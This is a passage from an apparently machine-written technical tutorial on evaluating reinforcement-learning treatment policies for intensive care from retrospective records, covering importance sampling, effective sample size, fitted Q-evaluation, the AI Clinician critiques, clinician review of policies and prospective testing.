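After three hours, the estimate relies on only 80 of the 10,000 patients. After ten, almost certainly no patient still matches the policy. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many such data sets, but that doesn't help a hospital with only one. If survival scores 1 and death 0, about 999 data sets in 1,000 would give an estimate of zero because no patient matches. A data set with one matching survivor would give 977. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same behaviour in the sepsis data, where the unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

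Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If 60 of the 80 matching patients survive, the weighted formula gives 75%. The unweighted formula also gives 75% if exactly 80 patients match, but if 100 happen to match and 75 of them survive, it gives 94%. The weighted estimate always stays within the range of the recorded returns, but it is biased when few patients match. With a single matching patient, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

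Per-decision importance sampling weights each hour's reward only by the choices made up to that hour, not by later ones. If the reward is based on blood pressure, the estimate for the first hour can use 2,000 patients and the estimate for the second can use 400, even though only 80 patients match the policy for all three hours. The method helps little when the reward is based on survival, because that reward comes at the end of the course and is weighted by every choice.

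All these versions need the probability of each treatment under the behaviour policy, which nobody recorded. The designer has to estimate it by predicting clinicians' choices from the patient's state, and the errors multiply. If the true probability is 0.2 each hour and the estimate is 0.25, the weight after ten hours is too small by a factor of about nine. In the weighted version, this error cancels out only if it affects all patients equally, which it usually doesn't. The predictions therefore need to be well calibrated, meaning that where the estimated chance of treatment is 20%, clinicians should have treated about 20% of the time.

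### How many patients the estimate depends on

The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 80 patients have a weight of 125 each, the effective sample size is 80. It is lower when the weights are unequal, because a few patients then dominate the estimate.

In *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, Volkers, Smit and Krijthe used data from 7,281 ventilated patients in MIMIC-IV and a method close to the AI Clinician's. One policy had a high estimated value on 1,457 test patients, but two of those patients had 46% and 25% of the total weight, which puts the effective sample size below four.

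Confidence intervals for such estimates usually come from bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the patients. Here the bootstrap distribution looked reassuring, but when Volkers and colleagues removed the two dominant patients, the estimates spread out and their lower bound fell. Resampling can't account for patients outside the data, so an interval that depends on two people may be far too narrow.

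Volkers and colleagues also repeated the procedure 40 times with different random splits of the data. In 47.5% of the repetitions, the learned policy did no better than the clinicians. The estimated values had a standard deviation of 53 on a scale from −100 to 100. A researcher who kept only the best of the 40 could have reported a large improvement. The AI Clinician was the highest-ranked of 500 models. If 500 policies are equally good, the highest estimate will on average be about three standard errors too high. Its researchers ranked the models by the lower end of a bootstrap interval, which is more cautious than ranking them by the estimate itself, but the example of the two patients shows how such a bound can fail. Candidate policies can also differ in the treatments they choose. When Gottesman and colleagues changed only the random start of the clustering in a simplified sepsis model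 with 100 clustered states, the new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices.

In the sepsis data with 750 states, only 25 of 3,855 test patients on average had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Longer stays are more likely to get a weight of zero because they give clinicians more chances to depart from the policy. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients. The estimate is therefore based on patients with unusually short stays, who may have been much less ill or may have died quickly.

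A policy that allows more than one treatment is easier to evaluate. If the new policy in the vasopressor example treats half the time instead of always, the effective sample size is about 2,600 after three hours and roughly 100 to 300 after ten. Gottesman and colleagues favour such policies partly because the software could offer doctors several options. But a good result for treating half the time does not show that treating every hour is safe, because that is a different policy.

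Volkers and colleagues penalised policies during training for departing from clinicians' practice. This made the estimates more reliable, but no policy consistently outperformed the clinicians. They also tried rewarding a large effective sample size directly, but this increased the sample size without bringing the policy any closer to clinicians' practice. A designer who trains on this measure therefore needs to check separately how often the policy agrees with clinicians.

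### Why never treating can look best

In Gottesman and colleagues' comparison, weighted importance sampling ranked a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above the clinicians, a random policy and the learned policy. The estimate for the no-treatment policy could use only the records of patients who never received either treatment, and most of them were not very ill.

Weights should correct for this, as they did in the earlier table of 200 patients. But suppose staff had treated all 100 severely ill patients and nothing else changed. Weights could not correct the estimate then, because the records would include no severely ill patients who waited. Weighted importance sampling would use only the 80 mildly ill patients who waited, and would put the recovery rate if everyone waited at 40% instead of the correct 25%. The clinicians' own recovery rate would be 38%, so withholding the drug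 from everyone would appear slightly better than their care.

This is a failure of overlap, because importance sampling requires that clinicians sometimes chose what the new policy recommends, in every kind of patient who would receive it. The weights should average about 1, but in this example they average 0.5 because half of the patients have no counterpart. An average far from 1 can also come from a badly estimated behaviour policy or a few extreme weights, and either is a reason to distrust the result. The weighted formula divides by the sum of the weights, so its estimate does not show whether their average is far from 1.

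Hidden confounding produces a similar error without such a warning. In the original example, 100 of the 200 patients waited. If the records omit severity, each of those 100 counts for two, so the weights average exactly 1, but the estimate for waiting is 34% instead of 25%.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for complete matching courses. It learns the score $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ once and following the new policy afterwards:

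1. Start with a score of zero for every state and action.
2. For each recorded step, add the reward to the discounted score of the action that the policy would take in the next state.
3. Fit a function, such as a neural network, that predicts these totals from the recorded states and actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new scores until they settle.
5. Average the scores of the policy's first actions over the patients' starting states.

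In the vasopressor example, no patient received ten hours of treatment in a row, but the records contain about 20,000 treated hours. Fitted Q-evaluation joins these hours into complete courses, so its estimate doesn't collapse as the courses get longer.

Joining them is valid only if the state contains everything that matters. Most of those treated hours were isolated, so if the state omits earlier doses, the method treats the tenth consecutive hour on a vasopressor like the first, although by then the drug may have reduced blood flow to the patient's fingers. And if the policy recommends a dose that nobody received in some state, the fitted function still returns a score. That score may be little more than a guess, and the method produces no weights or effective sample size that could reveal the problem.

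Fitted Q-evaluation can also repeat the mistake of judging a policy by its own model. When the states are discrete and the values are stored in a table, running it on the training records gives the same value as simulating the policy in a model built from counts in those records, provided that the records include every action the policy uses. The evaluation should therefore use patients who were not in the training records. Even then, errors in preparing the records can carry over and inflate the estimate, as they did in the diabetes simulator.

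Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, argue that fitted Q-evaluation can't detect a policy that copies the withdrawal of treatment from patients receiving comfort care. One of their two policies reduced the vasopressor dose as lactate rose. The evaluation can miss such a policy when almost everyone in a certain state died whatever they received. Stopping the drug and continuing it will then have nearly the same score, so the evaluation will barely penalise a policy that stops it for a patient who could have lived. Ren and Liao also claim that fitted Q-evaluation measures only imitation, which goes too far because the method estimates return, not similarity to clinicians.

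### Doubly robust estimates

Doubly robust methods start from a model's prediction and use weighted patients to correct it. For a single decision with outcome $r_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat{V}(s_i) + \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\big(r_i - \hat{Q}(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the predicted outcome of the recorded action, and $\hat{V}$ is the predicted outcome under the new policy. For a sequence of decisions, the same correction applies at each step, starting with the last and moving backward.

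The estimator is called doubly robust because it is correct if either the prediction model or the weights are correct. Suppose the policy treats all 200 patients, so the true recovery rate is 50%. A prediction model that ignores severity gives 38%. Among treated patients, the mildly ill did 32 points better than predicted and the severely ill 8 points worse. With correct weights, the mildly ill and the severely ill each represent half of the cohort, so the average correction is half of 32 minus half of 8, or 12 points, which brings the estimate to 50%. If instead the prediction model includes severity and the weights ignore it, the corrections cancel and the estimate is again 50%. If both ignore severity, as they must when nobody recorded it, the estimate stays at 38%.

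Long courses of treatment weaken the method because its corrections use the same weights as importance sampling. In the vasopressor example, almost no patients remain after five hours to correct the predictions, so the estimate for later hours comes mostly from the model. Gottesman and colleagues found evidence of this in the sepsis data. The weighted doubly robust estimate was higher for the learned policy than for the clinicians, with a fairly narrow spread. Weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no outcome model, had a wider spread and showed no clear advantage. The researchers attribute part of the difference to overly optimistic predictions from the model.

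### Did patients fare better when their treatment matched?

Many papers also compare the doses each patient received with those the policy would have recommended, and show that patients whose doses were close had the best outcomes. This argument is simpler and may be the most persuasive one to a clinician. Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality in their external data was lowest where clinicians' doses matched the AI Clinician's. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) made a similar comparison, and mortality was mostly lower where the doses differed little.

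Severity of illness alone can produce this result. In a hypothetical example, a drug has no effect, and 90% of 100 mildly ill patients and 50% of 100 severely ill patients survive. Staff give the drug to 20 of the mildly ill and 80 of the severely ill, while the policy advises against it for everyone. The untreated patients, whose care matched the policy, survive 82% of the time, and the treated patients 58%. If the drug instead raised survival by 10 percentage points for both mildly and severely ill patients, 68% of the treated patients would survive, still fewer than the 82% of untreated patients. The policy would still appear to be right, even though following it would cause more deaths.

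Gottesman and colleagues tested the argument with two clearly bad policies, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated. They plotted mortality against the difference between the actual and recommended doses. Both bad policies gave the same U-shaped curve as the learned one, with the lowest mortality where the difference was zero. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. This is partly because most recorded doses are small compared with the largest ones, so all but the top dose level lie close to zero on the graph. For most patients, the difference from the recommended dose is therefore nearly the same as the dose itself, and patients on high doses are the sickest.

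Averaging can also make treatment appear to match the policy when it doesn't. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 reply to critics that their graph used each patient's average difference between the dose given and the dose recommended. A patient who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little would therefore count as having received the recommended treatment. They published a second version using the total absolute difference, which fixes this problem but doesn't adjust for severity of illness.

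Lee and colleagues published VentPilot, a system for choosing ventilator settings, in the Journal of Intensive Care on 1 October 2026. Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, discusses it in Nonalgorithmic's commentary *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). VentPilot learned from 3,002 adults and also took account of intensivists' preferences. In 283 further patients at Seoul National University Hospital, those whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days (days alive and off the ventilator). The difference was 3.1 days in 1,011 patients at the Mayo Clinic.

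Lee and colleagues weighted the comparison to adjust for measured differences between patients, which makes it stronger than a simple graph, and the result held in a second country. But weighting can't adjust for differences that weren't recorded. Bihorac points out that treatment may match an algorithm's recommendations more often in patients who are easier to manage. A patient who is recovering steadily needs ordinary settings, and a policy learned from ordinary practice will tend to recommend them. When a patient suddenly deteriorates, the doctor may depart from those settings for a reason that isn't in the data. Such patients spend longer on the ventilator whether or not the doctor made the right decision.

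Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians. Nonalgorithmic stresses that this result is measured in units of reward and is not the source of the 5.0 days. Both results come from retrospective records, so an unrecorded reason for a doctor's choice could distort both. According to the commentary, Lee and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for further clinical evaluation. Nobody assigned patients to care guided by VentPilot, so the study can't show that using it would take anyone off a ventilator sooner.

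### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician's main result came from weighted importance sampling on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals, recorded in a private Philips database. The median estimated value was 84.5 for its policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Hospital mortality in those records was 16.4%. A value of 84.5 implies mortality of about 8% without discounting, and below 2% with discounting over a course of average length. No known change in fluid and vasopressor doses reduces mortality by nearly that much, which is a good reason to doubt the estimate. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* reported a similar advantage for its ventilator policy, with estimated returns of 83.3 and 84.1 in two databases, compared with 51.1 for clinicians.

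Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. They argued that the evaluation ignores difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the clinicians but hardly counts against a policy that would have done something else.

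Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients, but denied that this affected the AI Clinician, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. They added that the clinicians' policy resembles the no-drug policy more than the AI Clinician does, yet had the lowest value of the three. This comparison gives their argument little support, because the clinicians' policy matches every patient's treatment by definition and so is the only one of the three that can't benefit from a favourable selection of patients. Its low value is what we would expect if such a selection had raised the other two estimates. The reply doesn't report an effective sample size, which would have helped to settle the matter.

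In their criticism, Jeter and colleagues wrongly described importance sampling as part of the AI Clinician's training. The policy came from a transition model and policy iteration. But the AI Clinician's developers used importance sampling to choose among 500 models, so its bias could still have influenced which policy they kept.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Clinician, using hourly time steps and data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors. The best policy had an estimated return of about 40, equivalent to 30% mortality, in a group where 40% had died. Yet for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, built from a different group of patients, and that one hand-picked case proves nothing. They also noted that the patient's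 own doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, probably for a reason not recorded in the data. These objections are fair as a defence of the AI Clinician, but the rebuilt version is still useful evidence that a policy with a high estimated return can give advice that looks clinically dangerous.

Researchers also disagreed about giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Patients in the external data received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician would have given them 30% of the time. Jeter and colleagues warned that it might be treating people who did not need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues replied that most of the recommended doses were low, that early vasopressors may spare patients harmful amounts of fluid, and that a randomised trial had since found that earlier norepinephrine controlled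 shock better. The trial supports treating shock early, but it did not test whether the AI Clinician chose the right patients to treat.

The critics also questioned the external data. Only 2.3% of the patients in the Philips database reached the final analysis. In the MIMIC-III test patients, mortality nearly doubled when patients received much less fluid than the policy advised, while in the Philips data it hardly changed. Komorowski and colleagues explained that many hospitals did not record infusion rates, and that excluding those hospitals was safer than guessing the rates. They attributed the difference between the two datasets partly to the small size of the MIMIC-III test group and partly to uncertainty about whether restricting fluid is harmful. The exclusions seem reasonable, but they limit the test to hospitals with unusually complete records.

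Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, turned such concerns into three questions for readers of any study: whether the algorithm had all the information that influenced clinicians' decisions, how many patients the estimate really depends on, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future use. The guidelines conclude that hospital records are better suited to refining existing practice than to discovering new treatments. Three of the AI Clinician's researchers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote both the guidelines and the 2018 paper that found only 25 useful patients in 3,855.

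### A checklist for retrospective estimates

A hospital that receives a favourable estimate should ask for the following before giving it any weight:

1. How often clinicians chose what the policy recommends, separately for each level of severity and for each hour of the stay. An overall agreement of 70% can hide the fact that nobody has ever treated the sickest patients in the recommended way. For those patients, the records can't support an estimate.
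2. The effective sample size for complete courses, along with the largest individual weights and the typical length of stay of the patients who carry them. The designer should repeat the estimate without the few most influential patients. If the advantage disappears, the result depended on them.
3. The same estimate for simple policies, such as never treating, always treating, choosing at random and copying the clinicians. If never treating beats the clinicians, the estimator has failed on these data and can't vouch for the learned policy either. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, also recommends comparison with supervised learning and simple rules of thumb, and uses naive policies to choose between estimators.
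4. Results from several estimators with different weaknesses, including at least one that doesn't use a model of outcomes. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* applied weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation to three learned policies, and the confidence intervals overlapped. No ranking is justified in that situation. The choice of reward needs the same treatment, and *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, a study of ventilated covid-19 patients, evaluated its policies under different weightings of short-term and final rewards.
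5. A test on patients from later years and from other hospitals, carried out once, after the designer has chosen the final policy. The 2019 guidelines warn that a policy may stop working in the same hospital within a year if standards of treatment change. Success elsewhere is good evidence against a chance result or a quirk of local charting. It is weaker evidence against confounding by indication, which affects other hospitals' records too.

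## Having clinicians inspect the policy before any patient is treated

A value estimate is an average over patients, so it can rise even if some of them get worse care. Suppose a policy raises survival by 2 percentage points in 95% of patients and lowers it by 20 points in the other 5%. Average survival still rises by 0.9 points. A clinician who read the policy's advice for a few patients in the smaller group might notice at once that it leaves a MAP of 45 mmHg untreated.

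Clinicians also know things that the records don't contain, such as how fast norepinephrine works, what usually happens before a patient leaves intensive care, and what a surgeon's note implies about the next day.

### Comparing simulated patients with real ones

A clinician can compare a patient's simulated course under the policy with the real one. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, tested this on a reconstruction of the AI Clinician, which they built with its published code from 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions. The procedure has four steps:

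1. Choose cases in which the model is likely to be wrong. One rule picks states where the policy recommends much more aggressive treatment than usual, and where clinicians chose that treatment at most 1% of the time. Another picks starting states from which simulated patients do far better than the real ones did.
2. Simulate five courses from the patient's recorded state, treating the patient as the policy recommends.
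3. Plot these courses next to the patient's actual vital signs and treatments, and read them together with the clinical notes.
4. Note anything medically implausible, count how often it happens across all patients, and look for the cause.

The first rule led to a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay, staff had stopped or greatly reduced her fluid and vasopressor. An earlier scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and staff later gave her diuretics to remove fluid. Clinicians usually gave patients in her state about 30 mL of fluid in four hours, just enough to keep a drip open. The policy recommended 848 mL, which could have filled her lungs again, and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In most of the five simulated courses she was still on the vasopressor when she left intensive care, and in two she left within four hours of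 receiving it. Her simulated blood pressure hardly changed in the step after the dose, although a vasopressor takes effect within half an hour.

The second rule selected a man who had collapsed with pneumonia and a large lung tumour. He, his family and the staff eventually chose comfort care, and he died. In all five simulated courses, he received only modest amounts of fluid and vasopressor and was alive after 90 days. This is implausible given his notes, because neither treatment acts on a tumour. The model's state did not include the cancer.

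Two patients prove little, so Ji and colleagues counted how often survivors' courses ended while they were on a vasopressor.

| Courses that ended in survival | On any vasopressor at the end | On a large dose at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded discharges | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Records cut off after 20 steps | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated under the policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

They traced the problem partly to how the data were prepared. Each four-hour block records the highest vasopressor dose, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last block appears to have left while still on it. The AI Clinician's code also cuts records off after 20 steps and adds an artificial transition to survival or death. The model therefore treats a patient who is still seriously ill at that point as if the stay had ended.

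The cut-off also makes simulated stays end too early. Suppose every recorded patient spent exactly 20 steps in a single state. A table of counts would give a 5% chance of leaving at each step, so about 40% of simulated patients would leave within the first ten steps, although no real patient did. The average stay would still be 20 steps. The close match in average length that Komorowski and colleagues reported for their simulation therefore did not show that it reproduced the distribution of lengths. When Ji and colleagues plotted that distribution under the clinicians' own treatment, its shape was clearly different for recorded and simulated stays.

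The aggressive recommendation probably had another cause, the small number of examples behind it. Only six patients in the bypass patient's state had received the recommended combination, just above the AI Clinician's minimum of five, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 survived. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in the 100 states where clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment least often, with an average of 6.4 examples per treatment. Clinicians' usual choice included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, while the policy recommended one in 87. The 100 states make up 26% of the recorded steps, so the problem is not confined to a few unusual patients.

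### Giving advice only where clinicians disagree

Nobody can read a policy's advice for every hour of every stay, so Zhang and colleagues reduced their policy to a list short enough for clinicians to discuss item by item. They started from their 15,653 stays, with four possible actions and 123 variables for each hour.

The researchers first trained a program to predict clinicians' treatment, which gave them a measure of how similar two patients are. They counted an hour as a decision point if at least two treatments had each been given to 20 or more similar patients. They then grouped decision points into regions. They split a region further if patients on different treatments differed too much, or if more than 20% of courses left the region and returned within three steps. Such loops would let the algorithm postpone a patient's outcome indefinitely. This process reduced 102,844 hours with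 a MAP below 65 mmHg to 19 regions. The policy gives advice only in these regions and follows usual practice everywhere else.

They computed a policy for each of three rewards and compared the results with current practice.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Blood pressure reward | −0.44 | 771 |
| Risk of death reward | −0.48 | 785 |
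| Survival reward | −0.30 | 705 |

The effective sample sizes are unusually large for this field, mainly because the policies differ from clinical practice at only a few points. Zhang and colleagues also capped the largest weights, which raises the effective sample size but adds some bias. In a separate estimate, two of the policies lowered lactate by 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the clinicians.

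An earlier version, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, had 33 regions. The largest contained 117,730 decision points, about a fifth of the training data, so its averages would have been of little use to a clinician. After feedback from clinicians, the researchers added variables and restricted the method to patients with a MAP below 65. They take the larger gain over current practice (0.37, compared with 0.15 before) as a sign that these changes helped. But the score for current practice also changed between the versions, from −1.11 to −0.67, so the two gains are not on the same scale.

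Inspection was more informative than these scores. In region 2, blood pressure was only slightly low and most other measurements were unremarkable. Clinicians tended to give a vasopressor, with or without fluid, while two of the three policies recommended no treatment, which is reasonable. Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of fluid and vasopressor and needed a high concentration of oxygen. Clinicians often held back fluid, probably to protect the lungs, but the policy tended to recommend both treatments. An intensivist would want to examine such cases before accepting the advice.

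Two of the policies recommended no treatment in regions 17 and 18, which contained the patients with the most severe hypotension. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, so the algorithm learned that treatment brought little benefit. That may be true of many of them, but if the records don't show which patients were receiving comfort care, the policy would also withhold treatment from a patient who could have survived. Nanayakkara and colleagues found the opposite with another method, which recommended vasopressors for nearly all patients close to death. Neither result is a sound basis for deciding how to treat a dying patient.

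A more basic weakness is that the method selects situations in which clinicians treat apparently similar patients differently, whatever the reason. Clinicians may have no settled view, or they may see a difference that the records omit. Hidden confounding is likely to be common in the second case. The rule for splitting regions also allows the average of a variable to differ between treatment groups by up to one unit, apparently one standard deviation, so treated patients in a region could be considerably sicker than untreated ones.

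The way the method records treatment may also favour doing nothing. It merges consecutive hours in one region into a single visit and combines all the treatments given during that visit. A patient who recovers within an hour often has no time to receive treatment and so counts as untreated, while one who stays hypotensive for six hours is more likely to receive both treatments.

Clinical notes may not show why the doctors and the policy differed. Zhang and colleagues read the progress notes for 50 patients whose treatment differed from the policy's advice. The notes contained general plans, such as weaning vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for particular treatments. In one example, the researchers thought sedation for a breathing tube had probably caused the low blood pressure, but the state variables they list do not include sedatives.

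### Offering several policies

Ji and colleagues suggest that a policy may need to stay closer to clinicians' practice, and cite SODA-RL (2020) as one method for this. SODA-RL learns several policies at once instead of looking for a single best one. Its developers argue that past records can show which treatments clinicians use, but often not which of several reasonable treatments is best.

Before training, SODA-RL finds the 100 recorded states most similar to the patient's and, in the main experiments, forbids any treatment that clinicians chose in 3% of them or fewer. It then looks for a set of policies $\Pi$ that maximises

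$$-L(\Pi, \pi_b) + \lambda D(\Pi)$$

where $L$ measures how far the policies are from the clinicians' behaviour policy $\pi_b$, $D$ measures how much they differ from one another, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these aims. The formula contains no reward, so nothing in the training pushes the policies to outperform clinicians.

The developers used 10,142 hypotension stays from MIMIC-III, keeping 3,142 for testing. The possible treatments were 20 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They trained four policies at a time and discarded any with an effective sample size below 50. With a high $\lambda$, the two versions of the full method kept three policies each. Their average estimated values were 34.3 and 35.4, slightly below the 37.9 for the clinicians' actual treatment. In the second version, one policy mostly used lower vasopressor doses, and another combined various amounts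 of fluid with low to moderate vasopressor doses. With a low $\lambda$, the remaining policies were nearly identical.

Without the ban on rare treatments, all but one of the sets had no policies left. The remaining set had the highest estimated value of any set, 41.7, but each of its policies allowed forbidden treatments about 29,000 times on average. A team that ranked policies by estimated value alone would have chosen this set.

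Comparing several policies is a more useful task for clinicians than approving or rejecting one. For example, the developers show a 79-year-old patient for whom 14 of the 20 treatments were allowed. One policy favoured a low vasopressor dose and another a medium dose. The patient's MAP was 77 mmHg, lactate was normal, and no vasopressor had been given earlier. The doctor gave a low dose, but none of the displayed values explains why. A reviewer should find out whether the reason is missing or the timing is wrong before discussing which dose is better.

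Having several policies to choose from also creates a risk in use, because each value estimate assumes that staff follow one policy throughout a patient's stay. If a doctor picks the low-fluid option at ten o'clock and another policy's option at eleven, none of the estimates applies to the combination.

### Reviewing the records that determine the estimate

Clinicians can also check the data behind a value estimate. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* measures how much the estimate would change without each recorded step. If $\hat v$ is the estimate and $\hat v_{-j}$ the estimate without record $j$, the method flags the record when

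$$\frac{|\hat v_{-j} - \hat v|}{|\hat v|} > 0.05$$

For importance sampling, $j$ is a patient's whole course. Suppose a weighted estimate is 80 on the scale from −100 to 100, and one survivor with a return of 100 carries 46% of the weight, the same share as the most influential patient in the study by Volkers and colleagues. Without that patient, the estimate drops to (80 − 46)/0.54, or about 63.

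If no records are flagged, the estimate is at least stable. Otherwise, a clinician judges whether each flagged step is a typical response to treatment. If one is not, the team can reject the estimate, correct or remove the record and recalculate, or restrict its claims to patients whose estimate doesn't depend on that step. Sometimes a flagged step leads to a state in which no similar patient received the treatment the policy recommends. The team can then reject the estimate without asking a clinician, because there is no evidence about what follows. The version of fitted Q-evaluation used in the study scores the rest of such a course as zero, which is the best possible score when the blood pressure reward is between −1 and 0.

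The researchers tested these rules in a cancer simulator, where they knew the true value. When no steps were flagged, the error was under 1%. It was 38% when the flagged steps ended in a state without data, 23% when they came from very unusual patients, and 8% when they were typical.

For the hypotension records, they evaluated a policy that copied the most common treatment among the 50 most similar states. Even this cautious policy had six flagged steps, including the false blood pressure reading and the wrongly timed fluid described earlier. Moving the fluid one step earlier removed that record's influence. A team that finds a late time stamp should check all its records for the same error, because there are probably others.

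The 5% threshold can miss important records. If the policy scores 80 and the clinicians 78, a single record could account for the entire advantage and still fall below the threshold. Comparing each record's influence with the difference between the two scores would be better. Two records with similar errors can also go unflagged, because removing either one leaves the other in place. The list of influential records depends on the estimator too. When the researchers applied three kinds of importance sampling to the same data, each gave a different top five. Confounding by indication can also distort thousands of records slightly without making any one of them influential.

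### How far to trust clinicians' approval

Reviewers tend to accept advice that resembles their own practice. If a unit routinely gives too much fluid, its doctors may approve a policy that does the same and reject a better one. If a team revises the policy until reviewers are satisfied, their final approval is even weaker evidence that the policy is good. The team can measure this problem by having reviewers judge an unlabelled mix of the policy's advice, the treatments patients received, and randomly chosen doses. If reviewers accept the random doses almost as often as the policy's advice, their approval is little evidence of the policy's quality.

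Plausible explanations can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues' policies used less fluid and vasopressor than clinicians did, and the researchers cited evidence that intensive care patients are often overtreated. The policy in *Smart Imitator* recommended more vasopressor for sepsis than clinicians gave, and the paper cited trials suggesting that this improves outcomes. Both could be right for their own patients. But because a respectable explanation was available for either result, finding one doesn't test the policy. Reviewers should write down what treatment they would expect, and what they would consider dangerous, before they see the policy's advice. They should then judge that advice before learning whether the patient survived.

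Clinicians can read only a few cases in full. If 1% of recommendations are dangerous, a random sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% takes 299 cases. If clinicians find no dangerous advice in 50 random cases, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. They can find faults faster by choosing surprising cases, but those cases can't show how common the faults are, so a review needs both random and surprising cases.

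### Records of the review and reasons to stop

The team should fix the rules for choosing cases before anyone sees the results, and record them along with the versions of the data, model and policy. For each case, the record should include what the reviewer could see, the treatment the reviewer would have chosen, and the reviewer's verdict on the policy's choice, with the reason. Reviewers should answer separately, and the team should keep a record of their disagreements. If a finding leads the team to change the model, the next review needs new cases, because the changed model will probably do well on the cases that prompted the change.

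A single wrong time stamp calls for a correction and another round of review. The project should stop, at least until the team has found and removed the cause, if the review shows any of the following:

- The policy withholds treatment from severely hypotensive patients, or gives fluid to patients whose lungs are filling up, and the team can't justify this from evidence outside the records.
- Simulated patients often do something that real patients rarely do, such as leaving intensive care while on a vasopressor.
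- The policy's estimated advantage disappears when the team corrects or removes a few records.
- The advice depends on something that staff know but the software will not, such as a decision to give comfort care.

If the missing information can't be added, the team should exclude the patients it affects. If staff can't identify those patients at the bedside, the policy should not go on to a trial.

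## Testing learned policies on new patients

Few learned policies are tested on patients. Of the 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three tested a policy in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and 45 used only old records. None of the three human trials concerned blood pressure or sepsis, so they did not include the AI Clinician, published in 2018. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* argues that such models need prospective tests with safety outcomes before they guide treatment of the circulation.

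### What each stage can show

A team can move from records to patients in four stages.

| Stage | What happens to patients | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Nothing, because the records are old | Whether the advice and its estimated value hold up with another hospital's patients, staff and charting | Whether following the advice helps |
| Silent mode | They get usual care | Whether the software receives the right data in time, and how often its advice looks dangerous | Whether following the advice helps |
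| Small supervised trial | A doctor sees the advice and decides whether to follow it | Whether staff can use the system, and whether it often causes obvious harm | Rare harms, and any benefit over usual care |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or hospitals get the advice | The average effect of offering the advice | The effect on kinds of patients the trial left out |

In silent mode, the system runs on live patient data, but staff don't see its recommendations. This is the first chance to compare live data with the finished records the policy learned from. Suppose a nurse starts norepinephrine at 09:10 and charts it at 09:40 with the correct starting time. A research database will show the infusion starting at 09:10. But at 09:20, the live data show a MAP of 57 mmHg and no vasopressor, so the system may recommend starting a drug that is already running. The team can find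 this fault in old records only if those records also show when each entry was made.

The team can also check the transition model in silent mode by comparing each predicted MAP with the reading an hour later. Accurate predictions would show that the model still fits the hospital's current patients and practice, but, as with tests on old records, they would not be evidence against confounding.

Silent mode also lets the team collect information that the records lack. For a random sample of decisions, a researcher can ask the doctor why she gave or withheld fluid. If doctors often mention a heart scan, the colour of the patient's skin or a conversation with the family, and the state contains none of these, the team has found a likely source of hidden confounding before the policy has affected anyone.

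### RL-DITR and insulin dosing

One of the three systems that reached a human trial, RL-DITR, is model-based. Wang, Liu and colleagues built it from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai and described it in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023). It recommends insulin doses at seven times of day tied to meals and bedtime.

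Its patient model condenses a patient's history $o_1, \dots, o_T$ into a hidden state, then predicts the next hidden state and reward from the current state and the insulin dose:

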